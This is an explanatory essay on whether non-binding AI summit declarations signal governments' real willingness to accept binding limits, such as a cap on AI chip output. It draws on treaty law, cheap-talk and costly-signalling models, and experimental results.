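# Non-binding AI summit declarations: cheap talk or costly signals of commitment?

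## Summit declarations, treaties and the question of what a signature shows

A summit declaration is a text that governments publish together at the end of a high-level meeting, stating what they agree on and what they intend to do. Governments have issued them on trade, the environment, nuclear security and, since 2023, the risks of artificial intelligence. Most are non-binding, meaning they create no obligations under international law. A government that signs one and then ignores it may have broken a promise, but other governments cannot take it to court for doing so.

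When a government publicly signs a statement that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, people may infer that it would also accept a treaty limiting what its companies may build. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on how governments come to sign these texts and partly on what the signature commits them to.

### How governments write a declaration

At the G20, a forum of large economies whose leaders meet each year, most of the writing happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader has an emissary, known as a sherpa. The sherpas lead one of the forum's two official tracks, and finance ministers and central bank governors lead the other (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Fabricius (2025) reported in *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders’ Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* that the sherpas negotiated for more than five days before the November 2025 summit, then worked through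 the night and settled the text at 8:30 on a Friday morning.

By tradition, the G20 adopts a declaration only if no member in attendance objects. *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* (Gu, 2025) describes how the Johannesburg summit departed from this. The United States boycotted the summit and opposed the declaration, but the leaders who attended adopted it by what the South African hosts called "sufficient consensus". The United States and Argentina declined to endorse it. The decision rule affects what a signature shows. Where a single objection can block a text, drafters soften it until the most reluctant government can accept it, so unanimous endorsement may mean only that the text requires little of anyone.

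*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes the summits' informal governance structures, agendas set largely by each host, and ad hoc secretariat. Governments still bargain over the wording of the declarations. A draft of the Paris statement leaked at the start of that summit, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a *Times* report that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) and the environmental effects of AI. Such bargaining is good evidence that governments care about wording, but weaker evidence of what they would accept in a treaty, since a government may fight over a phrase simply to avoid giving its critics at home something to quote.

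The word "signature" is a little loose. Under the Department of Justice Canada's definition, international conferences commonly draft and approve declarations, and states do not sign and ratify them. Often no one physically signs the text. The host lists the governments that have agreed to the wording, and newspapers report that they have signed.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023. They moved to Seoul on 21–22 May 2024 and to Paris on 10–11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026, where the Swiss president announced that Geneva would host in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss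 President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

### What makes a text binding

Lawyers judge whether a text is binding by what the governments adopting it intended, and its title matters little. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since 1980) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". A declaration can therefore be a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the example of the 1984 Joint Declaration, in which the United Kingdom and China settled the future of Hong Kong. But diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are only stating aspirations, as governments were in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. A text's legal status can also change. Governments did not originally intend the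 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to be binding, but its provisions may have reflected customary law (rules that states follow because they regard them as law) or have become part of it since.

When a text leaves unclear whether it is binding, judges have to decide. Mathias Forteau, who is studying the question for the International Law Commission, a body of jurists at the United Nations, reviewed the cases in 2025. In 1978 the International Court of Justice considered a communiqué between Greece and Turkey, looking mainly at its terms and the circumstances in which it was drawn up. In 1994 the Court held that the minutes of a meeting between Bahrain and Qatar created obligations, even though Bahrain's foreign minister maintained that he had signed them only as a political record. By 2018, when it ruled on Bolivia's case against Chile over access to the Pacific, the Court was looking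 for an intention to be bound and considering all the evidence for it together. It found that a declaration signed by both countries' presidents did not show that intention.

Governments can spare judges from having to infer whether a text is binding by stating in it that it is not. In June 2026, Fife presented the drafting committee's draft conclusions to the Commission in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026). Under these conclusions, such a clause is normally enough to establish the participants' intent, although other provisions might contradict it. Committee members disagreed about whether the clause should create a formal presumption, and the draft conclusions do not include one.

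A treaty also takes more steps. After negotiators adopt the text, each state must separately consent to it. A signature alone can express that consent if the treaty provides for this, but states usually sign important treaties first and ratify them later. By ratifying, a state confirms to the others that it consents to be bound, and the delay gives its government time to seek approval at home. A US president, for example, needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

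Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A state that signs a treaty therefore takes on a modest legal duty immediately and a heavier one if it ratifies, whereas endorsing a summit declaration creates neither duty.

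However, a binding text need not be demanding. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights as the first legally binding treaty in the field, but reports criticism that it sets minimum standards with few obligations and no robust enforcement. Observers usually want to know whether a government would accept a binding limit, meaning a treaty obligation that restricts what a state or its firms may do or produce.

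### A cap on the output of AI chips

AI chips are the specialized processors on which companies train and run AI models, and an output cap limits how many may be made in a given period. Under a treaty of this sort, each party might agree that factories on its territory will produce no more than a set number a year, and let inspectors check. The details would be hard to work out. Newer chips do more work than older ones, so a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power every year unless the parties capped computing power instead. But the cap would be a concrete test of willingness, because it would be clear whether a government had held its factories to the agreed number.

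The cap is also a realistic example in one respect, in that few governments would have to agree to it, because the supply chain for advanced chips has only a handful of chokepoints. A treaty to cut carbon emissions needs the consent of nearly every large economy, because nearly all of them emit.

- **Taiwan.** The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company fabricates most of the leading AI chips, working from designs by firms such as Nvidia.
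- **South Korea.** SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package alongside the processor and without which it would sit idle for much of the time.
- **The Netherlands.** ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.
- **Japan.** Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, and much of the equipment that applies them.

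A government at one of these points has influence well beyond its borders, because a factory elsewhere cannot easily replace the missing machine or material. This influence matters because, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. China, which makes AI chips of its own, could stay outside a cap and owe nothing under it, but the parties would still limit what it could buy.

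The list leaves out the United States. American firms design most of the chips and supply important equipment, and some fabrication takes place there, so it is hard to imagine a cap without American consent. Taiwan's part in a cap might need a separate instrument, because the Convention applies to treaties between states and few governments recognize Taiwan as one. The small number of necessary signatures does not make any of them easy to get, since the cap would limit the industries of the same governments that would have to consent.

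Governments already make joint statements about the AI chip supply chain, though with a different purpose. According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026), India joined nine other countries in November 2026 in a pact on critical minerals, chip design and energy networks that aims to reduce their reliance on concentrated markets. A government can evidently sign a text about AI chips while wanting a more secure supply of them.

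### Sender, receiver and type

The legal tests above show whether governments meant a particular text to bind them, but not whether they would accept a different, binding text. To judge that, an observer has to infer governments' private intentions from what they say and do.

International relations scholars call the government that makes a statement or takes an action the sender, and the observer who draws conclusions from it the receiver. The receiver may be a rival government, an ally, a company or a voter. The sender's type is what it knows about its own intentions that the receiver does not, which here is whether it is willing to accept binding limits. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes the problem for AI as how policymakers can credibly reveal their intentions and assess those of others.

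Governments often have reason to mislead others about their willingness to accept binding limits. A government that appears ready for them may reassure voters who worry about AI, win a larger part in drafting later rules, or encourage a rival to hold back while its own factories carry on. Some governments may instead appear less willing than they are in order to get better terms. Anyone judging these statements therefore cannot correct for the problem by discounting them all by the same amount.

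Treating type as a yes or no is a simplification. Probably few governments would accept a chip cap regardless of the terms, and more would accept one if their main competitors did, so a claim that a government is "willing" needs to specify the terms. A government may also be unsure of its own type, because ministries disagree, elections change who governs, and a leader who sincerely wants a treaty may be unable to get it ratified. CSET adds that the motives of private companies, which lead much of the innovation in AI, may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. The yes-or-no version is still good enough to state the main question, provided the terms stay fixed.

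How much an observer should learn from a government's signature depends on how much more likely willing governments are to sign than unwilling ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks a government has a 10% chance of being willing to accept a cap. Suppose also that 95% of willing governments would sign a declaration on AI risk, and that 90% of unwilling ones would too, because it requires nothing of them. Out of 1,000 such governments, 95 of the 100 willing ones and 810 of the 900 unwilling ones would sign. The chance that a signatory is willing would then be 95 in 905, or 10.5%, so the observer would have learned almost nothing. If only 20% of unwilling governments would sign, that chance would be 95 in 275, or about 35%.

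A signature multiplies the odds that a government is willing by the chance that a willing government signs, divided by the chance that an unwilling one does. The same arithmetic applies to refusals. In the case where nearly everyone signs, only 5 of the 95 refusals come from willing governments, so a refusal cuts the estimated chance that a government is willing from 10% to about 5%. A refusal can therefore be more informative than a signature, but only if the government refused because of the text. The United States stayed away from Johannesburg over a quarrel with South Africa, so its refusal to endorse that declaration is a poor guide to its views on any one paragraph.

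Csernatoni criticises the AI summits as "pageantry" and their declarations as symbolic because nobody can enforce them. Enforcement is separate from the ratio. An observer could still learn something from an unenforceable text if unwilling governments mostly stayed away from it, but would learn little from an enforceable treaty with few obligations if they all joined. The quantity to estimate is the share of unwilling governments that would sign anyway, which depends largely on what they would lose by signing.

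## Cheap talk and when it carries information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the same, usually nothing, whether or not it is sincere. A signature on a declaration is cheap talk if a government unwilling to comply would lose nothing by signing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) add the conditions that the message does not bind the sender and the listener cannot verify it. They argue that such talk can still convey information. Words do not change anyone's payoff directly, but people act on what they hear, and a speaker who shares some of the listener's interests suffers when the listener acts on a falsehood.

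### What the term does and does not cover

In everyday speech, "cheap talk" suggests an empty or dishonest statement, but the technical term implies neither. If a government intends to accept a cap on its chip output and announces this at no cost, the announcement is cheap talk even though the government is telling the truth.

A precise statement can still be cheap talk. "Our factories will make no more than two million AI chips next year" is cheap talk if the government could announce it and then do otherwise without penalty. Most non-binding declarations are probably cheap talk, but their legal status alone doesn't make them so. A declaration is not cheap talk if signing it would hurt an insincere government more than a sincere one.

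Cheap talk models don't cover statements that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes them from models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A government would be making a verifiable disclosure if it opened its factories' production records to inspectors. But it could lie when pledging to keep AI under human control, because governments have no agreed way to measure that control.

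### The Crawford–Sobel model

Cheap talk can convey less the further the two sides' interests diverge. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she is good at it, the employer can ask her and trust the answer. If she wants the job regardless because it pays better, her answer is uninformative.

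*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives the simplest version of the model. The sender privately observes a state of the world, t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and then chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action, y. The receiver wants y to equal t and suffers a loss of (y − t)². The sender wants y to equal t + b, where b is called the bias, and suffers a loss of (y − t − b)². Both sides know b.

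In the chip example, t could be the strictest output cap the sending government would accept, from 0 for no cap to 1 for the strictest under discussion. The action y could be how far a rival government restrains its own factories in response. The rival wants y to match t, and the sender wants y to be somewhat higher than t.

In this setting, the rival cannot take exact reports at face value. If it did, a government at 0.30 with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.35 and get exactly the response it wanted. Coarse messages can still be credible, because a government with only a few to choose from can exaggerate only by a large step, which may move the rival's response further than the government wants.

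Suppose there are two messages, "low" and "high", and the boundary between them is at t₁. On hearing "low", the receiver knows only that the state lies between 0 and t₁, so it chooses the midpoint, t₁/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (t₁ + 1)/2. A sender at the boundary must be indifferent between these two responses, so its preferred response, t₁ + b, must lie halfway between them. Solving for t₁ gives t₁ = 1/2 − 2b.

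With more messages, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, by the same reasoning. If the lowest interval has length d, the N intervals have total length Nd + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, the largest possible number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

With a bias of 1/20, at most three messages are possible, because three give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. The boundaries between the messages fall near 0.13 and 0.47, which Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) also found by computer.

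| Message | True state | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A government at 0.40 wants a response of 0.45. The honest message, "middle", brings a response 0.15 too low, while "high" would bring one 0.28 too high, so the government tells the truth. These three vague messages cut the receiver's expected loss from about 0.083 to 0.016, which is roughly four fifths of the reduction that perfect information would achieve.

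Once the bias reaches 1/4, the condition fails even for two messages, and the sender can convey nothing. At any level of bias, there is also a "babbling" equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that neither side gains by abandoning alone), in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling implausible when people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof of the main theorem but confirmed the theorem itself.

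### Why communiqués are vague

The model gives one reason to expect vague communiqués. If governments could state precisely how far they would accept limits, each would be tempted to exaggerate a little, and listeners would discount the figures. Broad phrases leave less room for small exaggerations. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) cites Jeremy Stein's use of the same model to explain why the Federal Reserve's announcements about future policy can be credible but not completely precise.

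Some messages should also be vaguer than others. When senders want to seem more willing than they are, the top interval is the widest. In the example, "high" covers more than half of the scale. Enthusiasm for limits should therefore be harder to interpret than reluctance.

Still, vague texts are only weak evidence for the theory. Drafters who need every government's consent, as at the G20, also write vaguely, and would even if nobody were tempted to exaggerate. Statements that governments issue alone would be a better test, because no other government can veto a phrase.

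The assumption that both sides know the bias is also questionable for AI. A rival may be unable to tell whether a government is overstating its willingness in order to win goodwill or understating it to get better terms.

The model's main prediction holds up fairly well in the laboratory. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders conveyed less information as their preferences diverged from the receivers', but consistently revealed more than the theory predicts. Officials who draft communiqués for a living may be less forthcoming than experimental subjects, so it would be risky to expect the same degree of honesty at a summit.

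### What a refusal reveals

A government at a summit can usually only endorse or decline a fixed text, so it has two possible messages. In the two-message version of the model, more governments endorse the text as the bias, or temptation to look willing, grows. With a bias of 0.05, the 60% of governments with willingness above 0.4 endorse it. With a bias of 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.1 and 90% endorse it. The receiver then estimates signatories' average willingness at 0.55, barely above the 0.5 it would have assumed without any declaration, and that of governments that refuse at 0.05.

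The same pattern appears if there are only two types of government, those willing to accept binding limits and those unwilling. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a signature or a refusal multiplies the odds that a government is willing, so a ratio of 1 means the observer learns nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of willing governments and 80% of unwilling ones would sign, and that the observer initially puts the chance that a government is willing at 20%. A signature has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, and raises the estimate only to about 22%. A refusal has a ratio of 10/20, or 0.5, and lowers it to about 11%.

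A refusal changes the observer's estimate more than a signature does because it is rarer. The possible estimates after the summit, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original 20%. Since 82% of governments sign, a signature can raise the estimate only slightly, and a refusal, which comes from the other 18%, must lower it by much more to balance. If willing governments are more likely to sign than unwilling ones, a refusal moves the odds further than a signature whenever the two groups' signing rates add up to more than 100%.

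The reverse holds for a demanding text, where a signature is more informative than a refusal. If only 30% of willing governments and 5% of unwilling ones would sign, a signature would raise the 20% estimate to 60%, and a refusal would lower it only to about 16%. So observers should pay most attention to who declined an easy declaration and who accepted a hard one. Rosenstock (2023) makes a related point about AI developers in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, arguing that a signal's content depends as much on the messages senders did not choose as on those they did.

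But a refusal to sign suggests that a government is unwilling to accept limits only if unwilling governments are more likely to refuse than willing ones. Some willing governments may decline because they think the text is too weak. If this reduced the share of willing governments that sign from 90% to 75%, while 80% of unwilling ones still signed, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that a government is willing from 20% to about 24%. Observers therefore needed to know why the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025 before drawing conclusions about either country's willingness to accept limits.

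Silence may also be a bargaining tactic. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who knows which of two tasks is worth doing but withholds the answer because she wants to be hired as a manager, so her silence does not indicate which task it is. A government that will not discuss output caps before negotiations begin may likewise be saving a concession to trade. Silence is also not a refusal if the host never invited the government.

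### Statements that are in the speaker's interest to keep

Many scholars doubt that adversaries can learn much from costless statements. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, attribute to the political scientist James Fearon the usual argument that such messages about resolve are generally ineffective because states can get better settlements by exaggerating their resolve. Other theorists have described conditions under which costless messages can work. A pledge to keep AI under human control is a good test of these conditions, because nearly any government could make it without giving anything up.

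Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of statements of intention. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out. Suppose two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm going to the second restaurant". Her statement has both properties, because she wants to be where her friend expects her and gains nothing by sending him elsewhere.

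In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate passes neither test. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and each wants the other to cooperate regardless of what it plans to do itself. Two governments that each want to produce as many chips as possible, whatever the other produces, are in this position, and talk alone will not get them to cap production.

The stag hunt is harder to judge. Two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does better by doing the same. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the message is not self-signaling. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits still prefers the other to hunt stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make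 the same promise either way, so Aumann concluded that it should not be believed. Farrell and Rabin take the argument seriously but suspect that talking would do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt stag.

With these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is more than 87.5% sure that the other will do the same. A promise that raised her confidence from 86% to 88% would change her decision, but one that raised it from 20% to 22% would not. Cheap talk is therefore most useful between governments that already trust each other almost enough to cooperate.

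In Farrell and Rabin's other example, which resembles an output cap, one of two competing firms proposes that both cut production and go back to competing if either cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. But it is not self-signaling, because even a firm that plans to cheat would like its rival to cut production for a while. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin note that experimental evidence generally supports this caution. Dismissing a cheap-talk proposal for mutual limits as useless would therefore be too strong.

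The pledge on human control is barely self-signaling, because hardly any government would want others to think it had lost control of its AI, even if it had. Whether the pledge is self-committing depends on what the government believes. If the government thinks losing control would be disastrous for itself, it will maintain control regardless of what others do. The pledge is then credible, but observers learn only that the government intends to do what it would have done anyway. If the government fears human oversight will slow down its companies or armed forces, it may maintain oversight only if its rivals do. Aumann's objection then applies, since the government would want its rivals to keep their oversight even while it relaxed its own.

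Cheap talk can distinguish between senders if it attracts a response that only some of them want. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they will cut the price for a faster sale. Sellers willing to wait for a better price have a reason not to copy them. A pledge on human control could work similarly if other governments responded by asking to inspect AI laboratories, because sincere governments would presumably mind inspections less.

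### Speaking to two audiences at once

Farrell and Gibbons show that reaching more than one audience can make a public declaration more credible. A government discussing limits on AI addresses both foreign rivals, who decide how far to restrain themselves, and its own chip firms, which decide how much to invest.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unwilling government would gain 3 if its rivals wrongly thought it willing, but would lose 5 if its chip firms made the same mistake and cut their investment. A willing government would lose 4 if its rivals wrongly thought it unwilling, but would gain 2 if its chip firms thought so, because they would keep investing for the time being. In private, the unwilling government would lie to its rivals and the willing one would lie to its firms, so neither audience could trust what it heard. In public, both audiences hear the same statement,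 so a lie would gain the unwilling government 3 but lose it 5, and gain the willing one 2 but lose it 4. Both therefore tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

This works only if the firms believe the statement could affect them. The phrase "human control" doesn't refer to any product, factory or date, so a chip manufacturer would be unlikely to cancel a plant because of it. The unwilling government's potential loss then shrinks from 5 towards zero, and the government can mislead its rivals without alarming its firms. A promise to limit chip output to a stated number would worry the firms much more, so foreign governments would have more reason to believe it.

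Adding an audience can also destroy credibility, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suggest that if all statements in treaty negotiations or summit meetings were public, leaders might play to the public until only "vacuous posturing" was left.

Governments may also prefer to keep their intentions unclear. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a manager who has two candidates for one promotion and wants to keep both. The manager says nothing, so each stays in the hope of being promoted. Similarly, a vague declaration could let a government keep foreign partners hopeful about a treaty while its chip firms continue to build.

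### Reputation and private diplomacy

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different disputes. A state caught bluffing becomes less able to communicate, and less likely to achieve its goals, in the near future. A state may therefore be honest today so that others will believe it later. This incentive is separate from any penalties that voters or allies might impose for breaking a pledge.

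There is some evidence that governments remember how other states have behaved. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that a state's past actions were closely connected with whether others later initiated disputes with it, and that these effects extended beyond the immediate circumstances of the earlier dispute. But this evidence concerns international conflicts, and it does not show that a government caught exaggerating at an AI summit would lose credibility elsewhere.

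The larger problem for a pledge on human control is that other governments would struggle to catch a bluff. Officials could describe almost any AI system as under human control as long as someone could switch it off. With a cap on chip output, inspectors could compare the number of chips produced with the number promised. Under Sartori's mechanism, a government would therefore have more reason to be honest about a chip cap than about human control, though even with the cap it would have to care about being believed in later negotiations.

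Private conversations may convey more than public statements. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) accepts that costless threats sometimes cannot change perceptions in highly adversarial settings, but notes that scholars have identified several ways exchanges without direct costs can do so, even between adversaries behind closed doors. His book on diplomacy also emphasizes costless exchanges such as private discussions, according to the introduction to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2019).

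Such talks might work partly because diplomats can discuss several issues together. A government may have reason to exaggerate its objections to every proposed limit, but it has less reason to misstate which limit it minds most, because its negotiating partner might then concede on the wrong one. If officials privately indicate that they could accept a chip cap more easily than foreign inspectors in their AI laboratories, that ranking may be informative even if they overstate their objections to both.

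A pledge on human control that every government endorses in the same words does not show how each government ranks its priorities. Governments may have explained their priorities to each other while drafting it, but outside observers who see only the published text and the list of signatories cannot tell whether they did.

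## The four kinds of costly signal

A government with reason to exaggerate its willingness to accept limits cannot prove that willingness just by talking about it. It can try to prove it by doing something that an unwilling government would find too costly to copy. Scholars of international relations call such an action a costly signal, and they now distinguish four kinds according to when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid that cost by keeping its word.

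### The condition for separation

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper about education. Suppose an employer would pay able workers 2 and less able workers 1, but cannot tell them apart. A year of study takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for an able worker and 1 for a less able one, and it teaches neither anything useful for the job. If the employer pays 2 to anyone who has studied for a year and a half and 1 to everyone else, an able worker will study, because the extra 1 in pay outweighs effort worth 0.75. A less able worker won't, because her effort would be worth 1.5. The employer can then tell who is able by who studied. If it required only half a year, both would study, and if it required three years, neither would.

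Separation therefore requires that the signal cost an insincere sender more than it would gain by passing for a sincere one, and cost a sincere sender less than it gains by being believed. The first condition makes the signal credible. As Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the cost has to fall on a hypothetical dishonest sender, and an honest one may bear no cost. So a large outlay is not in itself evidence of sincerity. A government that hosts an AI summit spends money, but one unwilling to commit might spend as much for the prestige.

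In Spence's example, the signal costs the two types different amounts. Two governments that send the same signal usually bear about the same cost, so the signal can distinguish them only if they gain different amounts from sending it. With promises of restraint, the government that doesn't intend to keep its promise can be the one that gains more.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) brought two kinds of costly signal into the study of foreign policy. Leaders can sink costs by giving up something now that they can't recover whatever happens next. The purest case would be burning money in public. Leaders can also tie hands by arranging to suffer later if their promise or threat turns out to be empty. Fearon's main example of tying hands was the penalty a domestic public imposes on a leader who backs down.

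An invented case shows why the difference matters for a chip cap. Suppose a government offers to cap its output if its rivals cap theirs. If the rivals believe the offer, a sincere government gains 6 because everyone makes fewer chips, while an insincere one gains 9 because it keeps producing as its rivals hold back. Suppose the government then tries to prove its good faith by spending money on something visible. Spending 7 would deter a sincere government but still leave an insincere one ahead. Any sum large enough to deter the insincere government would also deter the sincere one. A fine of 10 for exceeding the cap works much better, because the sincere government never pays it and the insincere one would lose by cheating.

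Fearon was modeling threats, where this problem is less severe. A state that cares more about a disputed territory gains more when its opponent backs off, so it will sink more money than a state that cares less. In the equilibria of his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon noted that this is a puzzle, because real leaders sometimes do. Leaders in his models also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war.

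Real actions rarely fit only one category. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2004) argues that mobilizing an army, the standard example of a sunk cost, also ties hands. The government pays for the mobilization whatever happens, but it also becomes more likely to win a war, which makes fighting more attractive than backing down. Slantchev could think of few pure sunk costs in a crisis, except perhaps military exercises far from the likely battlefield. In his model, this double effect changes which states fight. States that value the disputed territory little do not mobilize, those that value it very highly mobilize enough to make the opponent give way, and those in between mobilize and then attack.

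The same mixture would appear with chips. A government that closed a production line to honor a cap would lose the revenue immediately, and it would find cheating harder afterwards because reopening the line would take time. An observer who counted only the lost revenue would underrate the signal. Altman and Quek (2024) conclude that many actions scholars have explained as sinking costs plausibly work in other ways, in particular by shifting the military balance or prepaying part of the cost of a war.

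Governments may also dislike tying their hands. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues from Cold War crises that states avoid doing so because a state that cannot back out may end up in the wrong war. They prefer commitments they can escape. A mistaken chip cap would do far less harm than a nuclear war, so governments may be less averse to tying their hands on AI. Still, a preference for flexibility would help explain why they keep choosing declarations over treaties, even when they sincerely intend to do what the declarations say.

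### Installment and reducible costs

A sender bears sunk costs when it sends the signal, regardless of what it does later, while tied-hands costs come later and depend entirely on what it does. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that timing and contingency can combine in four ways, and that scholars had named only two of them.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Can the sender avoid or recover it by keeping its word? | Example |
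|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an allied country |
| Installment | Later | No | Running that base every year afterwards |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Building shelters that would make a threatened war less deadly |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Making a public threat that it would be humiliating to drop |

Installment costs can be large. Quek cites a US Defense Department figure of $384 million in total for building special nuclear storage at existing airbases in Europe, and estimates that maintaining one such base costs about $260 million a year. But observers have reason to discount these costs, because costs in the distant future weigh less than costs today and the sender may stop paying. Quek argues that where stopping is easy, an installment signal may need support from a tied-hands signal. For instance, a promise to fund chip inspectors for 20 years would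 be more convincing if canceling the program carried a penalty.

A sender incurs reducible costs up front but can offset some of them by following through. Quek describes several ways this can happen in a crisis. A state that buys weapons early prepays part of the cost of a war. Evacuating civilians from a border makes a war less costly. A government that raises taxes for defense may lose votes, then look far-sighted if war comes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. That report was among the last that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received before he decided to propose a settlement.

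All of these examples reduce the cost of fighting. A government that wants to signal restraint instead needs a cost that it recovers by holding back. The simplest version is a deposit that it forfeits if its factories exceed the cap.

### What Quek's experiments found

Quek tested the four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to read about one kind of cost at one of three sizes (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). In the reducible version, for example, X had already paid 2 and would get back 2 if it carried out its threat. Participants rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

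| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high-cost threat was more credible than a costless one in three of the four versions. The exception was installment costs, where the rise of 0.35 was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Quek interprets this as people discounting future costs.

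A low cost raised the average rating only when it was reducible, by 0.93 (p < 0.001). In the other three versions, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the costless one, although none of those drops was statistically significant. Quek links these drops to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, since a determined sender would have chosen a bigger one. To explain the reducible result, Quek conjectures that if X can get its money back by carrying out the threat, it has a reason to do so whether the sum is large or small, and that people may find the wish to recover a loss especially easy to believe.

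Another reading of the numbers is less favorable to reducible costs. In both the reducible and tied-hands versions, a cost of 2 means that X breaks even if it carries out the threat and loses 2 if it doesn't. Participants rated the two versions about equally at a cost of 10 (4.95 and 4.91) and fairly close at a cost of 2 (4.04 and 4.18). The big gap is at zero, where the tied-hands wording scored 4.45 and the reducible wording 3.11, though both described a threat that cost nothing. So the low-cost reducible signal looks strong mainly because the reducible version's rating at zero was low, and the wording may have caused that. These results are not enough to conclude that a small refundable deposit persuades people better than a small fine.

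The experiments also involved threats by imaginary countries, and the participants were not diplomats. Quek points to another study in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did. Whether people read promises of restraint the same way they read threats is a separate question.

In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the participants who read about a costless threat still found it credible. In Quek's earlier games, which players played for real money, 51% and 56% of receivers backed down when faced with a costless threat. Audiences evidently give some credit to words alone, so a declaration may reassure the public more than the theory implies.

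### Joining an institution

A treaty combines two of these costs, since a state may incur one when it joins and another if it breaks the rules. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, built a model with both.

State A decides whether to join an institution. State B sees the decision and chooses whether to cooperate with A. If B cooperates, A either keeps its word or reneges. A is either reliable or unreliable, and only A knows which. The reliable type gains more from cooperation. In the chip example, the institution would be a treaty capping output, B would be a rival deciding whether to hold back its own factories, and reneging would mean exceeding the cap while the rival kept to it.

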